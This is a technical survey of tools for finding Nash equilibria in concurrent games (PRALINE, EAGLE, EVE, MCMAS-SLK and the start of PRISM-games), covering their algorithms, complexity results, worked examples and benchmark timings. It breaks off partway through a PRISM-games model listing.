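One-shot games with three or more players are hard to solve because the payoffs contain products of probabilities. PRALINE avoids these products by looking only for pure equilibria, which lets it handle any number of players and games that never end. Romain Brenguier developed it at LSV and presented it at a verification conference in 2013. His 2012 doctoral thesis, *Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, describes a tool that implements one of its algorithms.

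### The game file and the payoff

A PRALINE game file looks like a short C program. It declares integer variables, whose values together make up the state, and gives each player a payoff formula over those variables. One block lists the legal actions in each state, and another defines how a joint action changes the variables.

In the medium access game, two users share a channel, and each has enough energy for one transmission. Four variables in the input file record each user's remaining energy and number of successful messages. A user without energy can only wait, and transmitting uses up the energy even if the messages collide and are lost. A user's payoff in a state is their number of successful messages. PRALINE expands the file into a graph with 5 states and 10 transitions.

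Players maximise the limit superior of their payoff, the largest value that keeps recurring. A run that alternates forever between payoffs 0 and 5 is worth 5, the same as a run that stays at 5, although its average is 2.5. Payoffs that occur only finitely often have no effect, so delay does not lower a run's value. A modeller who cares about totals has to add a counter to the state, as the medium access file does with its message counts.

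### Suspects

In PRALINE's model, players see the states but not each other's actions. If the game enters a state that is not on the run they agreed on, they therefore have to work out who could have caused it. Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015) consider this limited view realistic for distributed systems, where only the effects of actions are visible. Their paper, *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, is the main account of the theory behind the tool.

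Let $m$ be the agreed joint move in state $s$, and let $\mathrm{Tab}(s,m)$ be the state to which it leads. If the game moves to $s'$, the suspects are the players who could have brought this about by changing only their own action:

$$\mathrm{Susp}((s,s'),m)=\{A \mid \mathrm{Tab}(s,m[A\mapsto m'])=s' \text{ for some legal action } m' \text{ of } A\}$$

Here $m[A\mapsto m']$ is the joint move $m$ with player $A$'s action replaced by $m'$. If $s'$ is the expected state, every player is a suspect, because $m'$ can be the action the player was supposed to play.

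In the medium access game, suppose user 1 should transmit first while user 2 waits. If both users lose their energy and no message gets through, user 2 must have transmitted as well. If nothing happens, user 1 must have waited. In other games, the players cannot always tell who deviated. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and the game moves to one state if the choices match and to another if they differ. If they agreed on heads and the choices differ, either player may have switched, so both are suspects. The response then has to work against both, because nobody knows which of them to punish.

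### The suspect game

Bouyer and colleagues turn the search for an equilibrium into a game between two new players, Eve and Adam. Eve tries to show that a run with payoffs $v$ is the outcome of an equilibrium, and Adam tries to refute her by finding a profitable deviation. A position consists of a state $s$ and a set $P$ of players who are still suspects. At the start, $P$ contains everybody. Each round has three steps:

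1. Eve proposes a joint move $m$, with one action for every player of the original game.
2. Adam chooses the next state $s'$. If he picks the state to which $m$ leads, he obeys Eve.
3. The new position is $s'$ with the suspects $P\cap\mathrm{Susp}((s,s'),m)$.

The set of suspects can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. Eve wins if no player who remains a suspect forever gets more than their payoff in $v$. If Adam picks a state that no single player could have caused, the set becomes empty and Eve wins, since a Nash equilibrium only has to rule out profitable deviations by a single player.

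Eve's winning region is the set of positions from which she can win whatever Adam does. For payoffs that depend only on what happens in the long run, as PRALINE's do, a run with payoffs $v$ is the outcome of a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when Eve can propose it and the play stays in her winning region as long as Adam obeys. Such a run is an equilibrium outcome because, if Adam deviates, the play is still in Eve's winning region, and the other players can punish the deviator by playing their parts of the joint moves with which she wins from there. EVE, whose players have temporal-logic goals, also uses the idea of punishing deviators.

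PRALINE stands for "Repellor ALgorIthm for Nash Equilibria". For a set $P$ of suspects and given payoffs $v$, the repellor set contains the states from which the players can hold every suspect in $P$ to no more than $v$. These are the states $s$ for which Eve wins the suspect game from position $(s,P)$. In the medium access game, the repellor set of user 1 for a payoff of 0 contains only the state after a collision, where user 1 has no energy left and has not got a message through. In every other state, user 1 has already succeeded or can still guarantee success.

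Bouyer and colleagues prove that the number of reachable positions is polynomial in the size of the transition table, even though the number of possible suspect sets grows exponentially with the number of players. Their proof uses the fact that large suspect sets arise only where the table is already large. Each suspect for an unexpected transition must have had at least two legal actions, so if ten players are suspects at once, the table has at least 2¹⁰ entries for that state alone.

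### Medium access worked through

Users cannot regain spent energy, so every run of the medium access game eventually stays in one of its five states, and the payoffs are those of that state.

| Where the run settles | Payoffs | Could one user have done better? |
|---|---|---|
| Both users wait forever | 0, 0 | Yes, either could transmit alone |
| Only user 1 ever transmits | 1, 0 | Yes, user 2 could transmit too |
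| Only user 2 ever transmits | 0, 1 | Yes, user 1 could transmit too |
| Both transmit at once and collide | 0, 0 | Yes, either could wait and transmit later |
| Both transmit in different slots | 1, 1 | No |

The last run is an equilibrium because neither user can get more than one message through. Eve proposes that user 1 transmits, then user 2, and then both wait, and no response by Adam gives either user more than 1.

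The collision fails because of what the users could have done before it, since neither can do anything about it afterwards. Eve proposes that both transmit, and Adam picks the state in which only user 2 has got a message through. Only user 1 could have caused this, by waiting. User 1 still has energy and user 2 has none, so a collision is no longer possible. Whatever Eve proposes next, Adam can let user 1 transmit, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. The starting state is therefore outside Eve's winning region for payoffs (0, 0).

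PRALINE prints a single solution for this game, with payoff 1 for each user, because it lists payoffs rather than individual equilibria. The game has infinitely many equilibria with these payoffs, since either user can go first and both can wait for any number of slots before that. For each solution, PRALINE can show one equilibrium, write the strategies to a file, or let the person running the tool play against them.

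### An equilibrium that depends on a threat

Nobody in the medium access equilibrium has a reason to deviate, so no punishment is needed. In LSV's second example, the threat matters. Two phones start with transmission power 0 and can raise it one level at a time, up to 2, but never lower it. More power improves a phone's own transmission, but it costs energy and disturbs the other phone. The payoff formula in the game file gives these values, rounded down, for phone 1 and then phone 2:

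| | Phone 2 at level 0 | Phone 2 at level 1 | Phone 2 at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone 1 at level 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 196 | 0, 210 |
| Phone 1 at level 1 | 196, 0 | 110, 110 | 76, 131 |
| Phone 1 at level 2 | 210, 0 | 131, 76 | 94, 94 |

As a one-shot game, this would be a prisoner's dilemma with an extra action. Level 2 is best whatever the other phone does, so the only equilibrium would be (94, 94), although (110, 110) is better for both phones. PRALINE finds that both outcomes are equilibria when the game is played over time.

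In the sample session, the user chooses the solution with 110 each and then makes phone 1 deviate from level 1 to level 2. PRALINE reports that phone 1 is the suspect and that its payoff has risen to 131. Eve's next move raises phone 2 to level 2 as well, which leaves phone 1 with 94 forever. The gain of 21 was temporary, so it does not affect the limit superior. This punishment also benefits phone 2, whose payoff rises from 76 to 94, but PRALINE would accept a punishment that hurts the player who carries it out.

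### The algorithm

A run on a finite graph eventually visits only states that it keeps returning to. The payoffs depend only on these recurring states, so the algorithm looks for suitable sets of them. Each set must be strongly connected, meaning that every state in the set can be reached from every other without leaving it.

Bouyer and colleagues designed the algorithm for Büchi objectives, where a player wants to visit certain target states infinitely often. Limit-superior payoffs are a generalisation, and the same method covers them. It starts with the whole graph as its candidate set $K$ and proceeds as follows:

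1. It takes each player's highest payoff in $K$ as $v$, because a run that keeps touring all of $K$ has exactly this value.
2. It solves the suspect game for $v$. Eve wins if the play visits only finitely often those positions in which a remaining suspect gets more than $v$ allows. A standard polynomial-time method finds her winning region.
3. It deletes the states of $K$ in which Eve does not win with everybody under suspicion, and the transitions that she cannot propose without leaving her winning region.
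4. If there was nothing to delete and $K$ is strongly connected, it keeps $K$. Otherwise, it splits what is left into strongly connected components and treats each of them in the same way.
5. For every set that it has kept, it checks whether Eve can get there from the start inside her winning region. If so, the run that goes there and tours the set forever is the outcome of an equilibrium.

Deleting states in step 3 is safe. When the candidate set shrinks, its highest payoffs cannot rise, so it gets no easier for Eve to hold deviators to them. If she loses from a state now, she would also lose from it with any smaller set.

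In the medium access game, the first split leaves the five single states. Steps 2 to 4 eliminate the first three rows of the table above. The collision state passes those steps, since no player can deviate once there, but it fails step 5 because Eve already loses at the start.

### Choosing the best equilibrium from the list

To find the welfare-optimal equilibrium, the user adds up the payoffs of each listed solution and picks the one with the highest total. For the two phones, the totals are 188 and 220, so the second solution is best. Because the algorithm keeps only the largest suitable sets, the list may be incomplete, but this method still works.

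The algorithm can miss equilibria. Suppose two players are in a state where both get 0, and they can visit a state where both get 1 only by pressing a button at the same time, after which they return. Never pressing is an equilibrium with payoffs (0, 0), since neither player can change the state alone. The algorithm starts with both states, computes payoffs (1, 1), finds nothing to delete and stops, so it never lists (0, 0). The two equilibria in the phone example appear separately only because power cannot go down again, which puts them in different components.

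If the algorithm leaves out an equilibrium, that equilibrium's recurring states lie inside a larger set that the algorithm keeps, and the larger set gives every player at least as much. The largest total payoff in the list is therefore the largest of any pure equilibrium. The list does not reliably show how bad an equilibrium can be, or whether a property holds in all of them. This reasoning applies to the published algorithm. PRALINE may differ from it in details, because Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues wrote in *Concurrent Games with Ordered Objectives* (2012) that the tool implemented their algorithms in part.

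### How hard the problem is for other objectives

The limit superior is a convenient choice because the problem is much harder for many other objectives. The table gives the complexity of deciding whether there is a pure equilibrium with payoffs within given bounds.

| A player wants to | Name | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a target at least once | Reachability | NP-complete |
| Never visit a bad state | Safety | NP-complete |
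| Visit a target infinitely often | Büchi | P-complete |
| Visit bad states only finitely often | Co-Büchi | NP-complete |
| Maximise the limit superior | Maximise order on Büchi objectives | P-complete |
| Achieve as many of several Büchi objectives as possible | Counting order | NP-complete |
| Have an even number as the smallest recurring priority | Parity | Polynomial time with one batch of NP queries |
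| Have a recurring set of colours that is on a given list | Muller | PSPACE-complete |

A P-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time, and a PSPACE-complete one can be solved with polynomial memory but probably not in polynomial time. For objectives that let players compare how often they have visited two sets of states, no algorithm can decide in general whether an equilibrium exists.

Finding equilibria is harder when players want to reach a target once than when they want to reach it infinitely often, because a run may have to choose between states that it can never return to. Bouyer and colleagues use this choice to encode a logical formula. One player goes through the variables and visits either "true" or "false" for each, and each clause is a player who wants the run to visit one of its literals. Some equilibrium lets all the clause players win exactly when the formula is satisfiable.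 With Büchi goals, the run can keep visiting every state in a strongly connected set, so it doesn't have to choose between them, and visiting extra states does no harm.

Bhaduri (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games*, asked how much harder the problem becomes when the equilibrium must also satisfy a minimum number of players. For the yes-or-no objectives in the table, the upper bounds stay the same, and the problem remains polynomial for Büchi goals. Bhaduri also considered equilibria where no run of the game, equilibrium or not, satisfies all the same players and at least one more. This version is also polynomial for Büchi goals, but for reachability, safety and co-Büchi goals the known upper bound is higher than NP.

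In all these results, the size of the game is the size of its full transition table, which can be exponentially larger than the PRALINE file. With $n$ phones and power levels from 0 to $L$, the power control game has $(L+1)^n$ states and $(2L+1)^n$ joint moves. For two phones and $L=2$, this gives the 9 states and 25 transitions that PRALINE reports. Five phones with levels up to 10 would give 161,051 states and about 4.1 million joint moves, from a file perhaps a page long. LSV's page gives no running times for its two examples, and both are far too small to show how the program performs on larger games.

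### Mixed strategies, chance and the state of the tool

PRALINE cannot find mixed equilibria, so it finds no equilibrium in matching pennies. Even when a game has a pure equilibrium, PRALINE can miss the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. For example, consider a version of matching pennies in which 10 is added to every payoff and each player can also leave. Each player gets 1 if both leave and 0 if only one does. The only pure equilibrium is for both to leave, which gives a total payoff of 2. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which both players show heads or tails with equal probability. Each then has an expected payoff of 10, for a total of 20.

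PRALINE's method cannot handle games with chance for a related reason. It treats an unexpected state as proof that a player deviated, but if moves or transitions are random, such a state can also arise by chance. Some problems are also undecidable, so no better method could solve them in general. Bouyer and colleagues cite two such results by Ummels and Wojtczak: the existence of an equilibrium is undecidable for stochastic games with reachability or Büchi goals, even in pure strategies, and similar problems are undecidable for mixed strategies without chance. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games*, by Bouyer, Markey and Stan, shows that three players with payoffs of 0 or 1 are enough to make the mixed-strategy problem undecidable if one of them must get the maximum payoff. The PRISM website has a version of medium access with chance, which PRISM-games solves by a different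 method and under different restrictions.

PRALINE does not appear to be under active development. LSV offers version 1.3 for download, and former LSV student Brenguier has a public repository for the tool with only five commits and no releases. Najib's *Rational Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) still covered PRALINE among recent model-checking tools. Users have to compile it from the OCaml source.

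## EAGLE, EVE and MCMAS-SLK: players with temporal-logic goals

PRALINE describes what a player wants with one number per state. Many requirements, such as "whenever I send a request, I eventually get an answer", do not fit this form directly. EAGLE, EVE and MCMAS-SLK let the user write each player's goal as a temporal-logic formula. A goal is either met or unmet, so a player gains from a deviation only if it turns an unmet goal into a met one.

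### Players as modules

EAGLE and EVE read games written in versions of Reactive Modules, a modelling language on which PRISM's language is also based. Each player is a module that controls some Boolean variables, and no two modules control the same one. A module sets its variables through guarded commands, each consisting of a condition and an assignment. In each state, the player chooses an assignment whose condition is true, and if there is none, the variables keep their values. All modules move at the same time.

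Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification*, use a file-sharing game between two peers, whom Najib (2017), in *Some Approaches to Rational Verification in Multiagent Systems*, names Alice and Bob. At every step, each peer either uploads or downloads, and a download succeeds only if the other peer is uploading at that moment. In slightly simplified notation, Alice's module looks like this:

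```
module Alice controls up_A, down_A
init
  true -> up_A := true,  down_A := false
  true -> up_A := false, down_A := true
update
  true -> up_A := true,  down_A := false
  true -> up_A := false, down_A := true
```

The commands under "init" set the variables at the start, and those under "update" apply at every later step. Bob's module is the same with B in place of A. The game has four states, and the peers can get from any state to any other in one step. Both peers want to download successfully infinitely often. Alice's goal is GF (down_A ∧ up_B) in LTL, which EVE uses, and AG AF (down_A ∧ up_B) in CTL, which EAGLE uses.

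### EAGLE: checking a proposed equilibrium

Toumi, Gutierrez and Wooldridge presented EAGLE in 2015. It checks whether strategies proposed by the user form an equilibrium, but does not search for equilibria itself. If it rejects a profile, the user has to propose another, and the rejection does not show whether the game has an equilibrium.

The user writes the strategies as modules too, with fewer choices than the original ones. Wooldridge and colleagues try two in the file-sharing game. A peer who alternates uploads first and then switches at every step. A peer who only downloads never uploads. The check works as follows:

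1. EAGLE runs the strategies together, which gives a finite graph of states, and uses ordinary CTL model checking to find out which goals hold on it. Players whose goals hold have nothing to gain and need no further attention.
2. For each player whose goal fails, it discards that player's strategy and keeps the others. A CTL formula can describe everything that could still happen, given the other strategies and the player's own module.
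3. A satisfiability solver looks for a graph on which both this formula and the player's goal hold. Any such graph contains a strategy with which the player would have met the goal, so the profile is not an equilibrium. If the solver finds none for any of these players, it is.

If both peers alternate between uploading and downloading, and both upload at the same time, neither ever succeeds and both goals fail. EAGLE then considers all behaviour in which Bob alternates and Alice is free to do anything. Alice could download all the time and succeed at every second step, so this profile is not an equilibrium.

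If both peers only download, both goals fail again. Bob's strategy satisfies AG ¬up_B, but Alice's goal requires up_B to be true again and again, so no graph satisfies both formulas. The same argument applies with the roles reversed, so this profile is an equilibrium.

Wooldridge and colleagues mistakenly add that in every equilibrium of this game either both peers meet their goals or neither does. If Alice only downloads and Bob only uploads, Alice meets her goal and Bob does not. Bob cannot gain by changing his strategy because Alice never uploads, so this profile is an equilibrium.

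A strategy in EAGLE may allow several choices at the same point, so a profile produces a branching graph rather than a single run. CTL goals such as AG EF reset depend on this branching.

Model checking takes less computation than testing satisfiability. Satisfiability is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that the worst case takes exponential time, and so is EAGLE's whole task. Najib identifies the satisfiability solver as the bottleneck in practice. He considered replacing its method, which builds a tableau of cases, with one that uses binary decision diagrams, a compressed representation of large sets of states. Wooldridge and colleagues describe EAGLE as an unoptimised prototype. Checking a profile of deterministic strategies against LTL goals is somewhat easier. Wooldridge and colleagues give its complexity as PSPACE-complete for iterated Boolean games, a simpler kind of module game in which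 players may set their variables freely at every step.

### EVE: from formulas to parity games

EVE, short for Equilibrium Verification Environment, does search for equilibria. Gutierrez, Najib, Perelli and Wooldridge presented it in *EVE* (2018) and gave the full algorithm and experiments in their 2020 paper. Its input is a set of modules and an LTL goal for each player. Strategies are deterministic and may use any finite amount of memory; unlimited memory would give no advantage for LTL goals.

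The algorithm works with parity conditions. Each state has a whole number, called a priority, for each player, and the player's goal is met if the smallest priority that recurs forever is even. No finite initial part of the run affects whether a parity condition holds, but it can affect whether an LTL goal holds. For example, "eventually p" is true once p has happened, whatever happens later.

**Turning goals into priorities.** For every LTL formula there is a deterministic parity automaton, a finite machine that reads a run state by state and accepts it exactly when the formula holds. EVE runs the automata of all players alongside the game. A state of the enlarged game consists of a state of the original game and the current state of each automaton, which records the relevant history. The players have the same strategies in both games, and every strategy profile meets the same goals, so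 the equilibria are the same. For Alice's goal, two priorities are enough, 0 for a successful download and 1 for anything else, and they can be assigned directly to the four states of the file-sharing game.

A player's punishment region is the set of states from which the other players together can make sure that the player's goal fails. To compute it, EVE builds a two-player game for each player. In every state, the coalition of the others chooses its actions, and then the player responds. The player can move second because the coalition's strategy is deterministic, so a deviating player could always have chosen the best response to it. EVE adds 1 to every priority in this game, which swaps even and odd, so the coalition wins exactly when the player's goal fails. The result is a standard two-player parity game without chance. Solvers for such games are fast in practice, although it is unknown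 whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists. In the file-sharing game, each peer's punishment region contains all four states, because from any state the other peer can download forever.

EVE goes through the possible sets of winners. For each set, it deletes every state that lies outside some loser's punishment region. It also deletes every joint move that would let a loser leave their own region by changing only their own action. On the runs that remain, no loser can profit by deviating.

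Finally, EVE looks for a remaining run on which all the winners meet their goals. This takes polynomial time in the size of the enlarged game. If such a run exists, there is also one that ends in a repeating loop, and EVE builds the strategies from it. All players follow this run, and if a loser deviates, the others switch permanently to the strategy that punishes that player. Winners need no threat because the run already meets their goals. EVE does not have to check that the designated losers lose, since a run on which one of them wins is still an equilibrium outcome.

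In the file-sharing game, every choice of winners leads to an equilibrium:

| Winners | A suitable run | Why nobody deviates |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | They take turns uploading | Both goals are met |
| Alice | Alice always downloads, Bob always uploads | Alice would never upload, whatever Bob did |
| Bob | Bob always downloads, Alice always uploads | Bob would never upload, whatever Alice did |
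| Nobody | Both upload, then both download, and so on | After a deviation, the other peer downloads forever |

Two alternating peers produce the same run as in the last row, but EAGLE rejects their profile because it checks the strategies and not just the run. Bob's alternating strategy does not react when Alice starts to exploit it. With EVE's strategies, Alice gets at most one successful download before Bob stops uploading for good.

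Deletion matters more in the medium access game. Suppose each user's goal is that their message eventually gets through. A user's punishment region is then PRALINE's repellor set for a payoff of 0, which contains only the state after a collision. The starting state is outside both regions, so every set of winners that excludes a user fails immediately. Only the set with both users works, and EVE would find a run on which they transmit in different slots.

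Players who punish a deviator may miss their own goals by doing so, and EVE does not check whether they would still carry out the punishment. Its equilibria therefore need not be subgame-perfect.

### The cost of the search

The expensive step is the first one. For a goal $\gamma_i$ of length $|\gamma_i|$, the automaton can have on the order of $2^{2^{|\gamma_i|}}$ states, so a game with state set $St$ and $n$ players can grow to

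$$|St|\cdot 2^{2^{|\gamma_1|}}\cdots 2^{2^{|\gamma_n|}}$$

states. Alice's goal has length 5, and the bound for it is about 4.3 billion automaton states, although two are enough. The other steps take polynomial time in the number of states of the enlarged game, but exponential time in the number of players, because there are $2^n$ sets of winners, and in the number of priorities. The punishment regions do not depend on the choice of winners, so EVE can compute each of them once and store it.

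Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals, even with only two players, so the doubly exponential worst case is unavoidable and EVE's algorithm is essentially optimal in theory. The problem is at least as hard for CTL goals. Checking whether a given profile is an equilibrium, as EAGLE does, is much easier than finding one. If there are more than two players and they cannot observe everything, no algorithm can decide in general whether an equilibrium exists.

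### Properties of some or all equilibria

A user can also give EVE an LTL formula φ and ask whether it holds in some equilibrium (E-Nash). EVE builds an automaton for φ as well and adds its condition to those of the winners in the last step. To check whether φ holds in all equilibria (A-Nash), EVE searches for an equilibrium in which φ fails. If it finds one, the strategies serve as a counterexample.

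Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge (2017), in *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, give an example where checking only the equilibria changes the verification result. Three processes pass a token around a ring, and only the process with the token may enter a critical section. A process can stay there for as long as it likes, so an ordinary model checker would report that the others may have to wait forever. If each process has the goal of being without the token infinitely often, it can achieve this by always passing the token on, so every equilibrium meets all three goals. The token then keeps moving, and every process gets it infinitely often. This result depends entirely on the goals, which the protocol's designer has to build into the processes.

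Tools that can only test whether an equilibrium exists can answer the E-Nash question, whether a formula φ holds in some equilibrium, by adapting matching pennies. Gao and colleagues add two players, one controlling a new variable $p$ and the other a new variable $q$. Their goals are φ ∨ (p ↔ q) and φ ∨ ¬(p ↔ q). If φ holds, both goals are met. If φ fails, one player wants the variables to match and the other wants them to differ, so in pure strategies one of them can always gain by changing strategy. The extended game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the original game has one in which φ holds.

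### What players can see

Unlike PRALINE's players, EVE's see each other's actions as well as the states, so they always know whom to punish. EVE therefore needs only one punishment region per player.

What players can observe may change the answer. Gutierrez and colleagues tested the tools on a three-player game that has an equilibrium if players see actions but none if they see only states. EVE found an equilibrium, while PRALINE and MCMAS reported that there was none. Each answer is correct for that tool's model of the players. A user has to decide which model fits the system, for example whether a phone on a network can observe what the other phones transmit or only the resulting interference.

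EVE's developers prefer visible actions because bisimilar games then have the same equilibria. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, with the same actions and the same true variables in each state. Temporal logic cannot distinguish them, and model checkers often merge equivalent states to save memory. If players see only states, this merging can change the equilibria. In the three-player example, splitting one state into two copies that behave identically creates an equilibrium for such players, because the copy they reach gives them information about who deviated. Merging the copies removes that equilibrium.

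### MCMAS-SLK: the equilibrium as a formula

MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems, and MCMAS-SLK is the version for strategy logic. This logic extends LTL with quantifiers over strategies and with an operator that assigns a strategy to a player. Writing ∃ and ∀ for the quantifiers, and $\gamma_A$ and $\gamma_B$ for the goals of Alice and Bob, one can express the existence of an equilibrium as

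$$\exists s_A\,\exists s_B\,(\mathrm{Alice},s_A)(\mathrm{Bob},s_B)\Bigl[\bigl(\neg\gamma_A\to\forall t\,(\mathrm{Alice},t)\,\neg\gamma_A\bigr)\wedge\bigl(\neg\gamma_B\to\forall t\,(\mathrm{Bob},t)\,\neg\gamma_B\bigr)\Bigr]$$

There must be strategies $s_A$ and $s_B$ such that, if Alice's goal fails when both peers follow them, it also fails when Alice plays any other strategy $t$ against $s_B$, and likewise for Bob. The tool needs no special algorithm for equilibria, and users could express other notions of stability in the same way.

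However, the implementation covers only memoryless strategies, in which a player's choice depends only on the current state. It can therefore miss equilibria that need memory and accept profiles that are not equilibria for players with memory. For example, suppose a single player can go from a central state to a left or a right room, must return after each visit, and wants to visit both rooms infinitely often. A memoryless player always chooses the same room, so no memoryless strategy meets the goal. The implementation accepts each of these strategies as an equilibrium because no other memoryless strategy does better, although a player who remembers the last room can meet the goal by alternating.

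To translate a module game into the input language of MCMAS, Gao and colleagues turn each variable into a separate agent. The obvious translation would instead list all $2^k$ ways a player can set its $k$ variables as separate actions. The formula then quantifies over the strategies of all the agents that belong to one player together, so they cooperate and deviate as a group.

For two players, they use a simpler test, which holds for iterated Boolean games such as the file-sharing game in essence is. An equilibrium exists if and only if at least one of these conditions is true:

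- Some run satisfies both goals.
- Each player can prevent the other's goal.
- One player has a strategy that makes the other's goal fail on every run but still allows some run on which their own goal holds.

The last condition covers the equilibrium in which Alice only downloads and Bob only uploads. With this test, MCMAS solved games with a few dozen states in under ten minutes, or up to about 10,000 states if the goals used only the operator X. Najib reports that an early prototype of EVE was a front end that translated modules for MCMAS, before the parity-game algorithm replaced this approach.

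### Running times

Gutierrez and colleagues compared EVE with PRALINE and MCMAS on two families of games. In the gossip game, servers switch between serving clients and exchanging updates, and each server's goal is to be in exchange mode infinitely often. In the replica control game, players vote on each other's requests to access shared data. The table gives the time in seconds each tool took to decide whether an equilibrium exists, with a limit of two hours.

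| Game | Players | States | Edges | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 3 | 8 | 27 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Gossip | 4 | 16 | 81 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 761 |
| Gossip | 6 | 64 | 729 | 16.6 | 255 | over 7,200 |
| Gossip | 7 | 128 | 2,187 | 203 | 5,156 | over 7,200 |
| Gossip | 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 4,697 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |
| Replica control | 3 | 4 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
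| Replica control | 5 | 6 | 112 | 1.43 | 6.86 | 1,729 |
| Replica control | 7 | 8 | 576 | 32.8 | 2,160 | over 7,200 |
| Replica control | 8 | 9 | 1,280 | 167 | over 7,200 | over 7,200 |

MCMAS is the fastest on the smallest games but falls behind abruptly as the games grow. EVE's lead over PRALINE increases with the number of players, and EVE is about 25 times faster for seven servers and 66 times faster for seven voters. EVE still needs more than an hour for eight servers, each of which controls a single Boolean variable.

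The gap is wider for questions about properties of equilibria. For the E-Nash question with four servers, EVE took 3.5 seconds, PRALINE 548 and MCMAS 3,258. Part of the gap arises because PRALINE and MCMAS do not support the question directly, so Gutierrez and colleagues had to use the trick with two extra players, which makes the game several times larger. PRALINE also does not accept LTL goals, so its times include converting them.

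Gutierrez and colleagues attribute EVE's speed partly to avoiding PRALINE's suspect game, which they describe as exponentially large in the number of players. Strictly speaking, the transition table grows exponentially, and the suspect game is polynomial in the size of that table. The measurements still fit the idea that the number of players is what matters. In the experiments with three-player games, PRALINE was only about 20 percent slower than EVE, even at around 50 states and 800 edges. MCMAS timed out after an hour on such games with 15 to 17 states. Because it considers only memoryless strategies, it reported no equilibrium on a 12-state game where the other tools found one.

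The gossip game is useful for measuring speed but does not show why one would reason about equilibria. EVE verified that in every equilibrium some server serves clients infinitely often. But the rules require servers that are in exchange mode together to go back to serving at the next step, so this property holds on every run and an ordinary model checker could have established it.

In the third experiment, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid with random obstacles. Each wants to reach the other's starting corner, and both must move at every step. The task is to determine whether there is an equilibrium in which they never collide. This is hard to see by eye because a robot may have to step aside by moving back and forth between two free cells, and some layouts have room for only one robot to do this. The table shows average times over five random layouts.

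| Grid | Any equilibrium | Equilibrium without collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.0 s | 1.6 s |
| 5 × 5 | 4.7 s | 22.5 s |
| 8 × 8 | 50.9 s | 121 s |
| 9 × 9 | 101 s | 6,003 s |
| 10 × 10 | 211 s | 6,871 s |

EVE takes 50 times as long to answer the collision question on the 9 × 9 grid as on the 8 × 8 grid, although the game graph hardly grows. Numbering nine columns takes four bits instead of three. The formula for "no collision" compares the robots' positions bit by bit, so it becomes longer and its automaton becomes much larger. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is translating the formulas and modules into a parity game, and that the remaining steps are fast. Shortening the formula can therefore save more time than shrinking the system.

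EVE is written in Python, and its code page, *Equilibrium Verification Environment*, also offers it as a web service.

### Welfare as a count of satisfied players

With yes-or-no goals, total welfare is the number of satisfied players. In the file-sharing game, the equilibria have totals of 0, 1 and 2, and taking turns is welfare-optimal. One could change EVE's algorithm to try the largest sets of winners first, instead of asking it about one total after another. The first set that succeeds then gives the maximum welfare, because every larger set has already failed. In the worst case, the algorithm tries all $2^n$ sets. Bhaduri's 2025 results on equilibria that satisfy a minimum number of players concern the same measure, for simpler goals such as reaching a target.

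The count leaves out most of what people usually mean by welfare. Alice meets her goal whether she downloads every second step or once every million steps. A user could write a stricter goal, such as a successful download within every three steps, but this only moves the threshold and makes the automaton larger. The count is also the same for the equilibrium in which only Alice succeeds and the one in which only Bob does, even if Alice's files matter far more.

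Wooldridge and colleagues suggest a richer model in which each player has several weighted formulas and prefers runs with a larger total weight. Neither EAGLE nor EVE accepts such goals. Najib's thesis studies players who maximise their long-run average payoff, and how an outside designer with a limited budget could add payments to give a game a desirable equilibrium. It gives algorithms and complexity results for these problems.

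The thesis considers only pure strategies, on the ground that an equilibrium in mixed strategies always exists and the existence question would be trivial. Such an equilibrium always exists in finite one-shot games but not in all games that go on forever, so the undecidability results for mixed strategies and for games with chance are a better reason. EVE therefore cannot represent a message that gets through with probability 0.9, or a player who wants to raise that probability to 0.95.

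## How PRISM-games represents a stochastic game and a property

The user gives PRISM-games two texts, a model of the game and a property to check. PRISM-games can represent, for example, a message that gets through with probability 0.9 and a player who wants to raise that probability to 0.95.

### The parts of a concurrent stochastic game

Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a concurrent stochastic game by these parts:

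- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to $n$
- a finite set of states, at least one of which is initial
- for each player $i$ and state $s$, the set $A_i(s)$ of actions available to that player there
- an idle action ⊥, which a player takes in any state where $A_i(s)$ is empty
- a transition function $\delta$, where $\delta(s,a)(s')$ is the probability that the joint action $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$
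- labels such as "crash" or "goal", which mark states so that properties can refer to them

A strategy assigns to every history a probability distribution over the player's available actions. The history includes all earlier joint actions, so players know what the others did in the past, as in EVE, but not what they are choosing now. If the players choose with probabilities $\sigma_i(a_i)$ in state $s$, the probability that they pick the joint action $a$ and the game moves to $s'$ is

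$$\sigma_1(a_1)\cdots\sigma_n(a_n)\cdot\delta(s,a)(s')$$

Suppose two users of a channel each transmit with probability 1/2, and simultaneous transmissions succeed with probability 0.75. The probability that both users transmit and succeed in the first slot is then 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.75, or about 0.19.

Turn-based games and Markov decision processes are special cases in which only one player acts in each state. If every transition probability is 0 or 1, the model is a concurrent game without chance, the kind that PRALINE and EVE accept.

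A reward structure can assign numerical rewards to states or to joint actions in states. A state's reward is added on each visit. One model can have several reward structures, for example one for time and one for energy, and rewards may be negative.

### The modelling language

Like EAGLE and EVE, PRISM-games describes players as modules with guarded commands. Its commands can also contain probabilities and refer to the actions of several players. The following listing is shortened and adapted from the rock-paper-scissors model on PRISM's website. It has two players who play repeated rounds. Text after `//` is a comment.

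```
csg                              // a concurrent stochastic game
player one  hand1  endplayer     // player "one" controls hand1
player two  hand2  endplayer

module hand1
  [r1] true -> true;             // rock
  [p1] true -> true;             // paper
  [s1] true -> true;             // scissors
endmodule

// same rules for player two, with new action names
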